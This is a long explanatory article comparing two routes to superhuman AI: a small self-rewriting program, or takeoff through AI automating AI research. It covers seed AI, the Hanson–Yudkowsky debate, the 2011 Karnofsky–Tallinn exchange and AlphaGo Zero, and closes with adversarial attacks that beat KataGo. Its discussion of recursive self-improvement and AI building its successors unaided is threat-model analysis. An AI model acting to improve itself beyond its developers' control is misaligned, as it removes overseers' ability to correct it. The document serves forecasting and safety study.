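# Sudden superhuman AI from a simple program, or takeoff through an AI that does AI research

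## Two ways AI could overtake people

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who study takeoff have described two main routes, and they disagree about which is likelier. The route would affect, among other things, how much warning people outside the laboratory would get.

In the *simple-program route*, a small or narrow program that is below human level in general suddenly becomes broadly superhuman, without capable predecessors. For example, five programmers might write a program that can inspect and change its own code. For a year it tidies its own routines and proves small theorems, but does worse than a ten-year-old at most other things. Then one of its changes makes it better at finding changes, so the next improvement comes sooner and does more. A few weeks later it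 outperforms every human expert at every kind of mental work, although no program had come close a month earlier. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that the traditional version of this story takes "days, weeks, maybe months", and he recalls its nickname, "brain in a box in a basement".

In the *research-driven route*, general AI systems reach the level of human AI researchers, and their work speeds up further AI progress. One hypothetical example is a large company whose AI system millions of people already use. The system consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure. The company's engineers use the system to write software, then to plan experiments, then to run them. Each version takes over more of the work, until one can do everything that a human AI researcher does. The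 company runs a hundred thousand copies of that version. They finish its successor in six months, where the human staff used to need two years, and the successor works even faster.

Both stories involve *recursive self-improvement*, meaning that a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements, so the term doesn't distinguish the two routes. The loop runs inside one program in the rented office, while in the company it runs through an organisation, with training runs, failed experiments and a queue for the computers. Someone looking back on a takeoff could tell which had happened by asking four questions.

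| Question | Simple-program route | Research-driven route |
|---|---|---|
| How general was the system just before it pulled away? | Good at one thing, or below human level at most things | As good as a human AI researcher, and competent at much else |
| Were weaker versions already in use? | None that anyone would have called capable | Yes, including some that were almost as good |
| How much compute did it need? | Little enough for a small team to afford | Large data centres, for training, for experiments and for running many copies |
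| Who did the improving? | Mostly the program, working on itself | Many AI researchers, with people alongside them at first |

*Compute* is the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI. It is probably the least reliable of the four clues, because a long research effort that uses a lot of compute might produce a program that needs little to run. An observer would have to count the compute used in the whole effort.

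The question about weaker versions is the most informative. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the world, and thought the second more likely. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a superhuman AI would already have transformed the world. The simple-program route requires an exception to this, in which the program is nearly useless below some threshold and overwhelmingly powerful above it, with little in between that anyone could have built and sold.

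A *narrow* AI does one kind of task, such as playing Go or reading X-rays. A *general* AI can take on most of the tasks that people can, including ones nobody specially prepared it for. There is no sharp line between the two. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) argues that narrow programs and brains differ in degree, because the brain's own algorithms look just as "dumb" up close. It also considers it plausible that general AI could come from combining a lot of narrow work. If that is right, "narrow before the jump" has to mean something like "able to do only a small share of human mental work a month earlier".

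### Good's machine and the seed AI

The idea of a feedback loop is older than either story. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to lectures the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. He described a critical level of complexity below which machines can only build machines simpler than themselves. Machines above that level can build more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". In 1951, Alan Turing expected that once machines started to think, they would soon surpass people.

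In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted on organism.earth). Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In the abstract, Good also guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that machines would design all the later ones.

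Good's argument starts from a machine that has already overtaken everybody when the loop begins. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), proposes steps leading up to such a machine, in which people do all the work. They would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. They would wait until this point to educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine".

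That places Good much nearer to the research-driven route, though the modern version requires only a system that matches human AI researchers, while the 1965 definition requires one that far surpasses everyone at everything. (A 1959 version, which Muehlhauser quotes, requires only a machine that is "good enough".) The 1965 argument shows that better designers would exist, but it doesn't account for how much harder each new design would be than the last. If the difficulty rose faster than the designers' ability, the explosion would slow down and stop.

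A *seed AI* is a program that starts weak and is meant to reach superhuman intelligence by rewriting itself. The term comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed to have invented it in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message from November 1999 (Yudkowsky 1999). The message describes an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build nanotechnology. In May 2000 Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a long document on how to build such a program.

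Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of this idea, had in mind a "seed AI" rather than any program that can edit its own code. A seed AI is below human level but already has some general understanding, which people have to supply first. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (2002), he responded to a correspondent who suggested treating self-improvement as an application on top of general AI. He guessed that about 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into making it self-improving and 10 per cent into making it friendly. The program in the rented office is cruder than a seed AI, so evidence against it counts for less against Yudkowsky's version.

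In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later collected as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *Foom* is their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to reveal itself only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson pointed out that such loops of improvement are common and that their gains usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that changed the growth rate of the world economy.

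The nearest real attempt was by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would make them better at building computer tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of the funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thinks this happened because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and a small team cannot supply them however good its few big ideas are.

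Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output turns back into its input, and thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He has a point, because Engelbart's tools got better while the people who used them stayed as clever as before, whereas a seed AI would be changing the thinker. This is a reason why the loop might be stronger in an AI, but it doesn't settle whether the loop would be strong enough for the AI to do without Hanson's thousands of small insights. Hanson's objection is less of a problem for the research-driven route, because a hundred thousand AI researchers are a large community of builders and users.

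### Speed and continuity

People often sort these scenarios into "fast" and "slow" takeoff. These terms have caused a lot of confusion because they don't distinguish how long a takeoff lasts from whether it contains a jump. In the following invented example, takeoff is short but has no jump. Suppose an index of AI ability is at 1 today, where 4 is the level of a good human researcher and 32 is far beyond anyone. The index first doubles in twelve months. Each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, because the better system helps with the work, so the next four take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. The index reaches 4 at month 18 and 32 shortly after month 23, so going from human level to far beyond it takes five and a quarter months.

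That curve has no jumps. The index was at 5 on one day and at 10 on a later day, and on each of those days people could have tested, sold or switched off a system of that ability.

Suppose instead that the index doubles every twelve months and never speeds up. It reaches 4 at month 24, and the next morning a new program scores 32. This is a *discontinuity*, a jump far above the earlier trend, usually measured in years of progress at the previous rate. Going from 4 to 32 takes three doublings, so this jump equals three years of progress. Jumps can also be small. If the new program had scored 6 and the yearly doublings had then resumed, the jump would have equaled seven months of progress, and the index would have needed almost two and a half more years to reach 32. That takeoff would have lasted far longer than the smooth one, despite its jump.

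"Gradual" here means without a jump, so a gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes curves like the smooth one above as "continuous, but fast". The blogger Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, weakly expects a smooth takeoff to also arrive at an earlier date than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI contributes to AI development throughout, while a sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously applied AI to that work until near the end.

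The older terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff are confusing because people define them differently. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, describes two sets of definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times higher than any rate the world economy has reached in recent decades. A takeoff that lasted a few years could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

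Continuous progress can look like a sudden jump to people outside the developer. If the developer in the first example had released a system at month 18 and then nothing until the index reached 32, customers would have seen an eightfold jump that the developer's staff had watched happen week by week. Whether progress was continuous depends on all the systems that existed, including those that were never released.

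### A new kind of AI from a small team

One possibility that falls between the two routes is that a small team discovers a new and much more efficient kind of AI. It would be general as soon as it worked, and it might never edit its own code. Yet it would need little compute and would have no capable predecessors of its own kind, even in a world full of other AI systems. Byrnes expects something like this, a sharp takeoff even without recursive self-improvement. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* likewise treats a jump around human-level AI without self-improvement as a separate question from whether a feedback loop will make AI more capable. Keeping the questions separate is useful because the small team's discovery would still be possible if weak programs could not make themselves powerful. It would also still be possible if AI sped up research at large companies, since the discovery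 might come out of that research.

### Where evidence can come from

Several cases offer different kinds of evidence about which route is more likely. A 2011 dispute over self-improving programs between Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, provides arguments but no data. AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go in three days, provides a measurement of how sudden progress can be in one narrow domain. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, and the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 are direct trials of self-rewriting, and the important details are where the improvement stopped and who had been helping. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible in a small device that uses little power. This makes it the best support for a *simple core of intelligence*, the hypothesis that a short, undiscovered algorithm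 accounts for most of general intelligence.

AI Impacts' study of past technologies gives a base rate for how often inventions have leapt far ahead of their trend. The leading laboratories' use of AI in their own research is the only place where an observer can watch a candidate route in operation, though the companies hold most of the records. A model from the research group Forethought examines whether, if AI did all the research, better software alone would keep progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, a scenario Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. The 2026 proposals to slow automated AI research are good evidence of which route the people closest to the work expect and are preparing for, but weaker evidence that those people are right.

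## Karnofsky and Tallinn's 2011 dispute over self-improving programs

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell was deciding what to tell donors about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's research organisation, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff wanted to work out how to make a superhuman AI "friendly", with goals that fit human values, before anyone could build one. Karnofsky had written on GiveWell's blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and upsides but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He thought its work would be useful only if AI arrived in a particular way, and he asked Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters, to defend that scenario.

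Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 with Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and then exchanged emails until 24 June. The published record, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), contains an early and fairly detailed argument against the simple-program route. On the call, Karnofsky said that a supporter of the institute had to believe in a "hard takeoff", the overnight development of a super-intelligent machine, and had to believe that it would happen through a computer rewriting its own source code. Much of the discussion that followed was about this self-rewriting.

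### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky set out most of his reasoning in an email of 15 May. Together with a point he had made on the call, it comes to five premises:

1. Where people fully understand the rules of an environment, a computer can simulate it, and a program can become superhuman there by trial and error. A chess program could do this even if its programmers had no deep understanding of how to win.
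2. To learn general intelligence this way, a program would need something like a perfect simulation of the entire real world, which isn't feasible.
3. Without the simulation, the program needs some other way to score changes to its own general intelligence. Its programmers could supply one only if they already understood what general intelligence consists of and could formalise it.
4. Programmers who understood that much could write a general AI directly and run it on better hardware than a brain. So a program that can write a general AI better than people can is probably a general AI already.
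5. In any field, including the study of intelligence itself, a team of people with computers will surpass unaided people before a computer does so on its own.

If all of this is right, a program that is below human level is very unlikely to rewrite itself, unaided, into a superhuman one.

Improvements in general reasoning are harder to score than improvements in chess. A chess program that changes how it chooses moves can play ten thousand games against its old version in an afternoon and keep the change if it wins more than half. If a program changes how it reasons about everything and scores itself on a set of puzzles, it will keep whatever helps with those puzzles, including tricks that are useless elsewhere. To find out whether it has become better at physics or at running a business, it would have to try those things in the world, where a single trial can take months.

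Karnofsky also appealed to history. As he understood it, people had worked out the right chess algorithm themselves and then run it on hardware that could do things they couldn't. He believed the overwhelming majority of useful superhuman programs were developed in much the same way.

Karnofsky (2012) restated the conclusion in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, writing that the ability to self-improve in the relevant way would probably come with or after strong general AI. He added that the idea of a self-improving algorithm sounds very powerful but had not led to many "explosions" in software so far.

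### A sudden jump without self-modification

Karnofsky thought a sudden jump was still possible. In an email of 12 May, he argued that once people had worked out how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers surpassed them "practically overnight" without rewriting any of their own code. The example is loose, because offices had used mechanical calculators for decades before computers. He thought that if people came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, they could program a computer to do it, and it would soon predict far better than anyone.

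Karnofsky compared the resulting system to Google Maps. The user states a goal, and the program goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and reports the best action. It also provides tools for inspecting the plan, but doesn't carry it out. Karnofsky considered this the most likely "basement AI" scenario, in which someone who switches theirs on a day before anyone else gains a decisive advantage and could ask it how to build superweapons.

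So a person can accept all five premises and still expect a small group to leap ahead of the rest of the world. This would be similar to the scenario Byrnes describes, in which a sharp takeoff happens without recursive self-improvement.

Tallinn told Karnofsky he had not considered such a scenario, and replied the next day. He argued that if the predictor could not foresee the effects of changes to its own code, it was not really more powerful than its makers, and there would be no takeoff. If it could foresee them and made the changes, the result would be the classic recursive takeoff. It might also be able to improve itself but not do so, but Tallinn thought this would be unstable because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that queried the predictor for improvements and then made them.

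Karnofsky did not accept that a powerful predictor would necessarily be able to improve itself. He could imagine one that cured every disease but could not identify any change to its own algorithm as an improvement in every domain. He argued that the human algorithm came from millions of years of real-world trial and error, which the machine could not repeat.

### Tallinn's replies

On 17 May Tallinn compared AI development to compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers use compilers to compile new versions of those compilers, and he expected AI developers to use early versions of a general AI to help build later ones. In June he added that software teams are always looking for programming talent, so they would probably put a capable program to work. He imagined a long, iterative project, and thought it unlikely that anyone would simply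 design an algorithm, type it in and run it.

Karnofsky agreed that developers would do this. But he replied that Tallinn was now describing people working in tandem with computers, not a "dumber-than-humans" computer that modifies its own code until it is smarter than they are. He could not see how such self-modification would be possible for a general intelligence.

The comparison with compilers favours Karnofsky. When a programmer adds a new optimisation to a compiler and compiles it with itself, the new copy may run faster. Compiling the same source code again with the new copy then produces an identical program, so further improvement requires somebody to think of another optimisation. Tallinn's reply describes well how the research-driven route might begin, but it gives little support to the simple-program route.

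Tallinn gave his answer about evolution on 21 June. He argued that human thinking is probably far from optimal because it evolved recently, from unsuitable materials, and in a body that had to do many other things. Evolution also selected for the survival of genes rather than for thinking well. He added that a machine would have abilities that people lack, such as following extremely long chains of inference. He therefore expected the first general AI to find plenty of easy improvements.

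Karnofsky accepted part of this. He saw a "substantial probability" that a general AI could improve its own prediction algorithm, and also a substantial probability that it could not, at least efficiently. Tallinn's argument is a good reason to think that abilities far above human level are possible. But it applies to a machine that has already reached human level, so it bears on how fast progress would be from there, not on whether a weak program could reach that point by itself.

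Tallinn's last argument was that Karnofsky's scenario depended on too many conditions. On 24 June he summarised it as a probability of over 99 per cent, barring disasters, that the first general AI will be an adviser like Google Maps, AND that it will have no side effects, AND that nobody will use it to create another kind of general AI. Tallinn gave this less than 10 per cent on the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably less than 1 per cent after weighing other evidence.

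There are only three conditions. If they are independent and each has a probability of 80 per cent, all three hold about 51 per cent of the time. For the joint probability to fall below 10 per cent, they have to average less than about 46 per cent each. Tallinn must therefore have thought that at least some of them were individually unlikely, which the heuristic by itself doesn't show.

Karnofsky answered that the summary was not exactly his position, and pointed out that any prediction can be rephrased as a long string of conditions. He thought the institute's scenario was the one with too many conditions. It required an AI that was self-improving, capable in every domain and acting on its own, and it required this to happen before any team of people with narrower AIs could make the institute's research obsolete. The simple-program route has similar requirements, so the heuristic counts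 at least as much against it.

Tallinn gave several other probabilities during the exchange, and they refer to quite different things.

| Date (2011) | What Tallinn was estimating | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | People dying in a disaster caused by general AI | "Double digits", so at least 10% |
| 10 May | A hard takeoff this century | "Double digits" |
| 13 June | Narrow AI preventing general AI, for example by making an all-controlling world government possible | Nontrivial, but well below 50% |
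| 21 June | General AI within two decades | At least 10% |
| 24 June | Karnofsky's scenario, as Tallinn summarised it | Below 10% from the number of conditions, probably below 1% overall |

None of these estimates is the probability that a weak program will rewrite itself into a superhuman one. The estimate for a hard takeoff comes closest, but Tallinn included other forms of takeoff in it, such as a group of scientists who exist as software quickly developing their own AI. He said he thought recursive self-improvement was more likely than a predictor that never improved itself, but gave no figure.

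Karnofsky did not give figures either. In his closing email, he wrote that the most likely outcome was that narrow AI would make the institute's work irrelevant. He saw another strong possibility that they had the whole framework wrong and that all these conversations would seem silly in fifty years. He gave most of the relatively small remaining probability to the Google Maps kind of AI.

### The 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky

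On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky and Amodei met Yudkowsky, along with Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says he expects AI to come from "humans and AIs building it together", because programmers would find it harder without an AI's help. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that programmers already had tools such as compilers and proof assistants. Karnofsky then asked whether Yudkowsky thought the practical route was a goal-directed system that helps you build it, or one that builds itself, and Yudkowsky replied, "Pretty much, yeah."

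This is closer to Karnofsky's view than one might expect from the person who coined the term "seed AI". Yudkowsky still doubted that commercial AI would lead smoothly to superintelligence, because he expected a sudden jump in how sophisticated an AI's concepts can be, which he called "the foom problem". Until then, he expected commercial systems to stay well below human levels of abstraction. As an example of what they might do before the end of the world, he described software that notices a user changing "Fred" to "George" in every variable name and writes a macro to finish the job.

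The forecast about commercial systems has turned out wrong. Commercial language models can do that task from a one-line request, and can also explain why the user might want it done. It is therefore hard to see how a superhuman AI could now arrive without capable predecessors. That doesn't rule out a jump from the present level. As Yudkowsky's position implies, people and AIs could build a system together and still have it far surpass them within a few weeks.

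Steinhardt raises a different objection in MIRI's (2014) summary of disagreements, where he maintains that AIs below human level will not have a huge impact on the development of later ones. If he is right, no feedback loop would start until AI was about as capable as people.

Another sceptic was Tom Dietterich, a professor of computer science at Oregon State University. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he did not rule out a chain reaction of recursive improvement but saw no evidence that one was likely. One of his reasons was that CALO, an assistant program that the US military funded in the 2000s, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. This is weak evidence about the long run, since engineers can usually find ways around storage limits, but it gives an idea of how far the learning programs of the time were from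 improving themselves without limit.

### Karnofsky's later views

In January 2014 Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the two of them "do not see eye to eye on AI", according to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). By September 2016, when he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he had come to see the risks of advanced AI as a major cause for philanthropy.

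He gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He had once assumed that AI experts ignored MIRI because they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco and meeting more of them, he concluded that most were uninterested in the subject. He had also learned more about deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He now thought that with reinforcement learning it might be much easier to build an agent that acts than a tool that only reports. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers.

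These were serious revisions to the Google Maps picture, in which people read the program's plan and decide for themselves. But they don't affect Karnofsky's claim that self-improvement comes with general AI or after it, and he did not withdraw it.

Karnofsky's more recent statements are closer to the research-driven route. In a 2023 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he argued that people focus too narrowly on superintelligence, and that machines of merely human ability could transform the world if enough hardware existed to run tens or hundreds of billions of them. In a July 2025 interview on the charity's podcast, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded after he joined Anthropic, he describes a phase before superintelligence in which AI is "human-level-ish". He suggests that even a few months of it could yield "millions of person-years" of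 work. Karnofsky is no longer a disinterested observer, since his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and he has a large financial stake in the company.

### How the premises have fared

Karnofsky was right that trial and error works in a domain with known rules, as AlphaGo Zero later showed by learning Go from games against itself. His reading of history applies less well today, because developers now train the most capable programs instead of writing the algorithms by hand.

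Nobody has simulated the entire real world, but fast trial and error turned out to be possible for many useful tasks beyond board games. In programming and mathematics, a computer can quickly check whether software passes its tests or a formal proof is valid. Programming is a large part of AI research, so a program could become very good at some of the work of improving AI this way. Training it to judge which research ideas are worth months of effort would still be much harder, because nothing checks those judgements quickly.

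The premise that someone would have to formalise general intelligence has held up worst. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its predictions. They then adjust it further using people's ratings of its answers and automatic checks. Nobody had to define intelligence for this. The first stage measures only how well the model predicts text, but models that became very good at it also gained a surprising range of other abilities.

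This removes Karnofsky's main reason for thinking a weak program could not improve itself. Such a program could change its own learning procedure, train a test version and check whether the predictions improved, much as human researchers do.

The obstacle now is the number of attempts the program would need. In an invented example, a small team's computers take a day to train each test version, one in every two hundred of the program's ideas works, and each success makes it 1 per cent better. It would need about 70 successes to become twice as good, which would take 38 years. Better ideas would greatly shorten this, but having good ideas for improving AI is most of what makes someone a good AI researcher.

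Karnofsky concluded that a program able to write a better general AI is probably general already. This may still be true without the premise he based it on, but it is less certain, because it then depends on good ideas being rare and tests requiring a lot of resources. If intelligence has a simple core that a program could stumble on using few resources, the conclusion fails.

Experience so far supports Karnofsky's view. The AI systems that help AI researchers most are language models, which can also translate, tutor and draft contracts. Narrow programs can improve an AI a little, for instance by searching for better training settings, but none has gone on to reach general ability.

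The prediction about teams has held up best. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit entire files. Tallinn also predicted this when he compared early AIs to compilers. Steinhardt's doubt that AIs below human level would matter much to their successors looks mistaken.

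The premise that teams will come first doesn't settle how long people will remain useful in them. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that people had always had to come up with the ideas. He thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 an AI system, when told to, would be able to make a better version of itself with no further help.

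## AlphaGo Zero: superhuman at Go in three days

AlphaGo Zero is the strongest real example of a simple program becoming superhuman quickly. In 2017 the Google-owned AI company DeepMind gave it the rules of the board game Go and no advice on how to play. After playing against itself for three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

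In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to search. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning programs and games, explains that nobody could find good rules of thumb for Go either, so programs had to learn the game from data.

DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo programs learned first from human games and then from games against themselves. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) notes that AlphaGo consisted of fairly standard pieces and recalls one of its engineers calling it "really a very, very simple program". AlphaGo Zero was even simpler, because it had one neural network instead of two and used no human games.

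### How AlphaGo Zero learns

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop in which a network guides a search and the search then trains the network. The network takes in the current and recent positions. It outputs a probability for each possible move and a value *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its parameters start out random, so both outputs are worthless at first.

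Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each branch the search follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move so far, and *U* is a bonus for exploring:

*U* = *c* × *P* × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

*P* is the network's probability for the move, and *c* is a constant. The search therefore begins with moves to which the network gives a high probability. As a move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and *Q* counts for more.

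Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B only 5 per cent. The search tries A several hundred times but finds that the opponent has a strong reply, so it tries B more often. By the end it has visited B 1,000 times, A 400 times and the other moves 200 times in total. Each move's share of the visits gives a new and better probability, which is 62.5 per cent for B and 25 per cent for A.

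The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result *z*, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The second term penalises differences between the network's probabilities *p* and the search's probabilities *π*. In the example, it pushes B's probability up from 5 per cent towards 62.5 per cent. The third term (with a different constant *c*) keeps the parameters *θ* small, so that the network doesn't fit particular games too closely.

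After training, the network can immediately predict some of what previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from those better predictions and finds better moves again. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

### The results and the hardware

After three hours of training, the program greedily tried to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

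Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11. They rated all the versions on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

| Version | Milestone | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
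| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | No | 5,185 |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to three games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, the best program at shogi, or Japanese chess, in less than two, and AlphaGo Lee at Go in eight. The fully trained chess version won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. DeepMind chose the match conditions, including a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory for Stockfish's table of positions, so the score may somewhat overstate AlphaZero's advantage.

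These times are short because the training used a huge amount of hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs), while 64 newer TPUs trained the network. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games played in those first four hours.

AlphaGo Zero played its matches on four TPUs, the figure people often quote for its hardware. Its training used 64 graphics processors just to update the network, plus the hardware that played the games. If a game lasts 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, 4.9 million games would take about twelve years to play one after another. To finish in three days, it must have played well over a thousand games at once.

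### How large the jump was

Computer scientists had worked on Go since the 1960s. Silver and colleagues mention two earlier programs that learned by self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, which reached only a weak amateur level. Programs that used tree search reached a strong amateur level, but they relied heavily on hand-written Go knowledge. Before October 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full board, and by January 2017 the best professionals were losing every game.

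That is a very fast change by the standards of the preceding decades, but most of it happened before AlphaGo Zero. The step from AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero is the smallest in the table, at 327 points. In three days, AlphaGo Zero repeated progress that programs trained on human games had already made. It therefore had capable predecessors, while on the simple-program route there would be none. Its learning also progressed smoothly, so someone who stopped the run on the first day would have had a mediocre Go player.

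The improvement was also limited to the network's play and the quality of the games it trained on; the learning procedure stayed as people had designed it. Human design choices mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues found that a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points to the old design, and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these changes added roughly as much strength as the step from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master.

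AlphaZero was general only in that the same learning method worked for all three games. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each, and the copy that had mastered chess could not play Go.

### Why it worked in Go

Go has four features that made this kind of learning possible, and someone running a restaurant, for example, has none of them.

Go's rules are exact, so the program can compute what every move will do to the board, whereas a restaurant owner who raises prices can only guess how many customers will leave.

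The rules also provide a perfect simulator, so the program could play millions of simulated games, as Karnofsky's premise about trial and error requires. The owner can try perhaps one new menu per season, and has to spend money testing it in the restaurant.

Every game of Go has a clear winner. A restaurant, by contrast, might make more profit this year by using cheaper ingredients, lose its regular customers the next year, and find it hard to tell which decision was responsible.

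Finally, the program always faces an opponent at its own level, because it plays against itself. A beginner who plays only against champions loses every game and learns very little from the results. In self-play, each side wins about half the games, however strong the program is. This works even at the beginning, since two players who place stones at random still produce a winner.

### Blind spots left by self-play

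A program that plays only against itself may never learn to handle positions that it doesn't create. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an attacking program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it would learn KataGo's weaknesses.

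The researchers' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules gave the attacker more points. After they blocked this trick, a second attacker found a more serious weakness. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misses many chances to save its stones, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

This cyclic attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although the attacker had trained with less than 14 per cent of KataGo's compute. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but human experts can copy its method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other superhuman programs with the same weakness, including the Chinese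 program FineArt.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker stopped winning, but a new one with a larger ring won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move.
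- The researchers trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A fresh attacker then beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute.
- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old type was to blame. The cyclic attack worked on that too, which leaves self-play itself as a likely cause.

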